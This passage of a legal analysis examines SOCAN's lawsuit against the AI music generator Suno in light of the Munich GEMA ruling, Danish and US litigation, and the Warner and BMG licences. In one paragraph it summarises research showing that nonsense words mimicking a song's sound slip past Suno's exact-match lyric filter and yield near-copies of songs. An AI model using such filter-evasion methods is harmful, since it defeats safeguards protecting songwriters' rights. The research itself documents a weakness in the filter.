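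SOCAN does not need to prove that the model is a copy, because its present claim is about performance. The finding would matter more if SOCAN added a reproduction claim. Canadian courts treat a copy as made where the copying happens, which is a serious obstacle to a claim over training done in the United States. But if Suno also kept its model on an edge server in Toronto or Montreal, and a judge accepted that the model contained "Photograph", there would be a copy in Canada. The Canadian Act covers reproduction "in any material form whatever", which is broad enough to make the argument worth trying. SOCAN should therefore ask Suno where it has stored each version of its model.

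### Who communicated the songs to the public?

GEMA lost on one point that matters a great deal to SOCAN, its claim that Suno made the six songs available to the public by offering a model that contained them. Under German law, making a song available means that people can reach it from a place and at a time they choose. The court held that GEMA had not proved this. A user who may need 176 attempts to get "Atemlos" cannot choose when to hear it.

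Canada's section 2.4(1.1) uses very similar words, and both provisions reflect the same international treaty, so a Canadian judge has good reason to take the German court's analysis seriously. That analysis weakens SOCAN's allegation that Suno infringes simply by opening its platform to Canadians, at least for songs that the model reproduces only occasionally.

GEMA won on a fallback argument, with the court holding that offering the model infringed a more general right to communicate works to the public, which German courts derive from European Union law. The court found it enough that anyone could register and might receive one of the songs. It noted that the service had 2.2 million visitors in October 2024, so even a song that appeared once in 176 attempts could reach many people.

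These two conclusions are in some tension, because the song was too hard to retrieve for Suno to have made it available but easy enough to retrieve for Suno to have communicated it to the public. European law allows both because its general right of communication to the public is wider than the specific right of making available. To reach the same result, a Canadian judge would have to read section 3(1)(f) as similarly broad and deal with the *CCH* ruling that one transmission to one person is ordinarily not public.

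SOCAN has an easier route, because all 150 tracks on its list were on Suno's public platform. In Munich, GEMA said its case was about the generator, not what users later published. Suno argued that if anything could make the songs available to the public, it was the separate streaming service, which was not at issue. SOCAN is now suing over that service. Suno may explain that it was only describing the limits of GEMA's case, but its earlier argument will still be awkward for it.

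The Munich judges also said that other people could reach a track only through its direct web address unless a user actively published it. If the same was true for the tracks on SOCAN's list, someone must have chosen to publish each one. That would give Suno a better argument that its users share responsibility, though its own servers would still have streamed the songs.

### Suno or its users?

The Munich court held Suno directly responsible for the outputs. Suno had chosen the training data and designed and trained the model, while GEMA's prompts contained no musical instructions. The court concluded that the model had determined the music, and that the user had not copied it by pressing the button.

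For the same reason, the judges denied Suno the protection that European law gives neutral hosts, which merely store other people's material. They regarded the outputs as Suno's own. Canada's protections for hosts and network services are worded differently but also depend on the company playing a limited role, so SOCAN could use the same reasoning to argue that they don't cover Suno.

GEMA did not upload any audio, so the court's reasoning about Suno's responsibility would not apply in the same way to a track that a user made from an uploaded recording.

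The German court held that a company in Suno's position should have known of the risk that its model would reproduce its training data, noting that researchers had shown in 2021 that language models can do this. It also cited YouTube tutorials that taught people to make covers of famous songs with Suno. Similar evidence could help SOCAN show indifference if it has to prove authorization. But the German court needed to find only negligence to award damages, and negligence is easier to prove than authorization.

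The evidence also helps to date Suno's lyric filter. GEMA said that Suno had no such protection when GEMA sued in January 2025. In February, a Reddit user was surprised to get an error message after entering original lyrics. If the filter caused the error, it was in place by early 2025.

The court also cited research that suggests a way around such a filter. In a 2025 study, Roh, Novack and colleagues gave music generators nonsense words that imitated the sound and rhythm of real lyrics. A filter that looks for exact words would miss these prompts, and Suno's model was especially likely to respond to them with music close to the original song.

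### Training in the United States

The most unusual part of the judgment concerns copying that took place entirely in the United States. A German statute lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court, and the Munich judges read it as covering infringements abroad. Reed Smith notes that only collecting societies can use this route, and only when the foreign acts are linked to a German case.

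The judges then applied American law to the copying that took place in the United States. They researched it themselves, using the statute, the case law and a specialist library in Munich, and concluded that Suno's training was not fair use.

The Munich court distinguished Suno's case from two American rulings from 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California held that training a language model on lawfully purchased books was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of harm to their market. The Munich court noted that Suno's model had produced recognisable versions of whole songs, whereas the *Bartz* plaintiffs had not alleged that the model's outputs copied their books, and the model in *Kadrey* reproduced no more than about 50 words at a time.

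SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that the court found all four fair use factors counted against Suno. The outputs served the same purpose as the originals, since people listen to both for entertainment. Suno had also bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing hidden address that makes downloading difficult, and the court treated this as bad faith. GEMA submitted a post by a Suno investor as evidence that Suno could replace ordinary listening. The investor said she had moved most of her listening from a streaming service to Suno.

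This reasoning is weakest where it moves from six songs to the training process. A model that copies a few songs but generates millions of new ones may still have a largely transformative purpose. The court answered that it had to judge the use of these six songs, and that Suno had not explained why it needed them in particular. An American judge might instead ask whether Suno needed a large and varied collection of music.

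Little of this helps SOCAN directly, because SOCAN has not sued over training and Canadian law has no equivalent of the German rule for collecting societies. The finding about YouTube could still matter if Suno argued fair dealing in Canada.

### The German orders and a possible appeal

The court prohibited Suno from copying the six songs to train a model in the United States, storing them in a model in Germany, or communicating them to the German public through its generator. Each breach could cost up to €250,000. Suno must also disclose how often it used the songs and what it earned from them, so that GEMA can calculate damages. The court has not yet set an amount.

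The order to pay covers only four of the six works because GEMA did not claim damages for "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan". Each of those songs has three writers, and one had not signed the agreement that gave GEMA the rights to AI uses. German law allows the other two to seek an injunction without him. Suno challenged GEMA's ownership of almost every work in the case, and SOCAN will probably face the same challenge, since its claim involves 137 songs, many by several writers. But SOCAN should not need a new agreement about AI, because it is asserting an ordinary performing right that songwriters have assigned to it for decades.

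The German injunction names six songs. It offers no precedent for the wide injunction SOCAN wants.

The judgment was not final when SKW Schwarz described it in mid-August. King (2026) reported that Suno would explore all its options, including an appeal. German law normally gives the losing side a month to appeal after receiving the full judgment, so Suno probably had to decide by September or soon after. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce the prohibitions if it deposits €150,000 as security for each. The Munich court declined to refer any questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but a higher German court could still do so.

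A Canadian judge may find the German reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it. SOCAN would also need its own evidence that Suno's model had memorised "Both Sides Now", because the German judgment alone would not prove it. SOCAN could perhaps repeat GEMA's method and keep every output, so that Suno could not accuse it of hiding failed attempts.

### Koda's case in Denmark

Koda, GEMA's Danish counterpart, sued Suno in Copenhagen in November 2025. It accuses Suno of training on songs from its repertoire without a licence and points to outputs that resemble songs by Danish acts such as Aqua and MØ. The case appears to be pending.

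Denmark and Germany both apply the EU's copyright directives, so the Copenhagen court can draw on the Munich ruling more readily than a Canadian court. It could disagree with that ruling, particularly on whether a model contains copies. If it asked the EU's Court of Justice to settle that question, the answer would bind German courts too. For SOCAN, the most useful result would be a second set of tests showing that simple prompts produce existing melodies. A Danish decision on the EU's exception for text and data mining would be much less useful, because Canada has no such exception.

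### The American lawsuits

The major record labels sued Suno in Boston in June 2024 over 560 recordings. Warner has since settled, and Universal and Sony are continuing. The court has not yet ruled on whether Suno's training was fair use. In September 2026, the labels filed a second lawsuit, which covers 60,202 recordings and the new v6 model. Suno has asked the court to pause that lawsuit.

The second lawsuit greatly increases the amount at stake. American statutory damages range from US$750 to US$150,000 per work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement:

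| Lawsuit | Recordings | At US$750 each | At US$150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 560 | US$420,000 | US$84 million |
| September 2026 | 60,202 | US$45 million | US$9.03 billion |

The highest figure is more than Suno's US$5.4 billion valuation, though a court would be unlikely to award the maximum for every recording. Even the minimum would be many times the C$2.74 million that SOCAN has requested for its 137 songs. Losing on fair use in Boston would probably threaten Suno financially far more than losing in Toronto.

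The labels concentrate on training partly because American law lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording as long as they do not copy the recorded sounds themselves. A Suno track that sounds just like a label's recording may therefore not infringe the label's copyright, but the copy Suno made to train its model might. This rule does not protect someone who copies a song's melody and lyrics, so it would not help Suno against a songwriter's claim.

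Music publishers have also sued Suno. Their cases are closer to SOCAN's because publishers own musical works. In November 2026, the owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music brought their own claims. If any of these plaintiffs proves that an output copied a particular song, SOCAN could learn from the musical analysis and might be able to reuse it for the same song. But the American court would apply its own test of similarity and a definition of public performance that the Supreme Court of Canada declined to follow in *Rogers*.

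Independent musicians are suing Suno over training and outputs in proposed class actions, which a judge must certify before they can proceed as class actions. As of early December 2026, none of the American lawsuits appears to have produced a final ruling on infringement.

A proposed class action by the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell concerns musicians' voices and identities. Even if it succeeded, it would have little bearing on SOCAN's case, because SOCAN's rights are in songs, not voices. In Canada, a claim for exploiting someone's identity normally depends on provincial law, so a musician would probably have to bring it in a provincial court.

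The evidence from the American cases could help SOCAN more than a ruling on fair use. American lawsuits give each side broad access to the other's documents. SOCAN can rely on public admissions, such as the one Suno made in Boston about YT-DLP. But court orders usually keep internal messages and technical records confidential, so SOCAN would have to request those in Canada.

### The licences from Warner and BMG

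Warner and Suno settled Warner's part of the Boston lawsuit and announced a licensing agreement in November 2025. Warner said its artists and songwriters could choose whether to let Suno use their names, voices, likenesses and compositions in new AI-generated music. Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones, which led to v6.

The agreement also restricted downloads. Suno said that free users could play and share tracks but not download them, and that paying users would have a monthly download limit but could buy more. These limits could reduce the number of copied songs that reach Spotify. They would do less to address SOCAN's main complaint, because tracks that can't be downloaded may still be available to stream on Suno's site.

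BMG, a record label and music publisher, has also licensed music to Suno. The companies have not disclosed what Suno pays, how Warner and BMG divide the money among artists and songwriters, or exactly which rights each licence covers in which countries. Neither licence is likely to cover the Canadian performing rights that SOCAN controls.

If SOCAN used the Warner deal to estimate what Suno should have paid, Suno could reply that the payment covered recordings, voices, goodwill and the end of a lawsuit, so it is a poor guide to Canadian streaming royalties.

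SOCAN may also have trouble finding out the price Warner accepted. In *Sable Offshore Energy v. Ameron* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada held that settlement negotiations, including the agreed amount, are privileged because confidentiality encourages settlement. The BMG licence might be easier to obtain if it did not settle a dispute. Neither deal is an admission that Suno's earlier training was unlawful, since companies often pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

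### What SOCAN wants from a licence

Under SOCAN's ART principles, an AI company should get permission before using music, pay for it, and disclose what it has used. The Warner agreement partly meets the first principle by letting artists and songwriters choose whether to take part. Warner is presumably being paid, but outsiders cannot tell whether its songwriters receive a fair share. The agreement is weakest on transparency, because neither the price nor a full list of the music is public.

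SOCAN has not named a price for a licence to Suno, but in 2024 GEMA proposed that companies offering AI music generators pay 30% of their net income from the service. If Suno earned C$8.3 million a year in Canada, as in the earlier example, and the percentage applied to all of it, the fee would be about C$2.5 million a year. SOCAN is seeking a single award of C$2.74 million in statutory damages for 137 songs, which suggests that a licence could be worth more to it over several years. GEMA's percentage is one seller's asking price, and a Canadian court would not have to accept it.

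SOCAN has also worked with Musical AI, a company whose software is designed to estimate how much each song in a model's training data influenced an output. A licensing system could use those estimates to divide royalties. It could then pay songwriters whom the lawsuit cannot help because their music shaped a track without reappearing in it.

Such estimates are hard to check. A listener can recognize Cochrane's melody in an output, but nobody can confirm by listening that the software is right to attribute 0.3% of a new country song to "Life is a Highway", and another method might produce a different figure. Attribution also requires a reliable list of the songs used in training, which is easier to provide for a licensed model than for one that Suno trained on millions of files from the open internet.

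An influence score would not prove infringement in the Federal Court either, because copyright law allows songwriters to influence one another. SOCAN and Suno could still agree to use the scores to divide licence fees.
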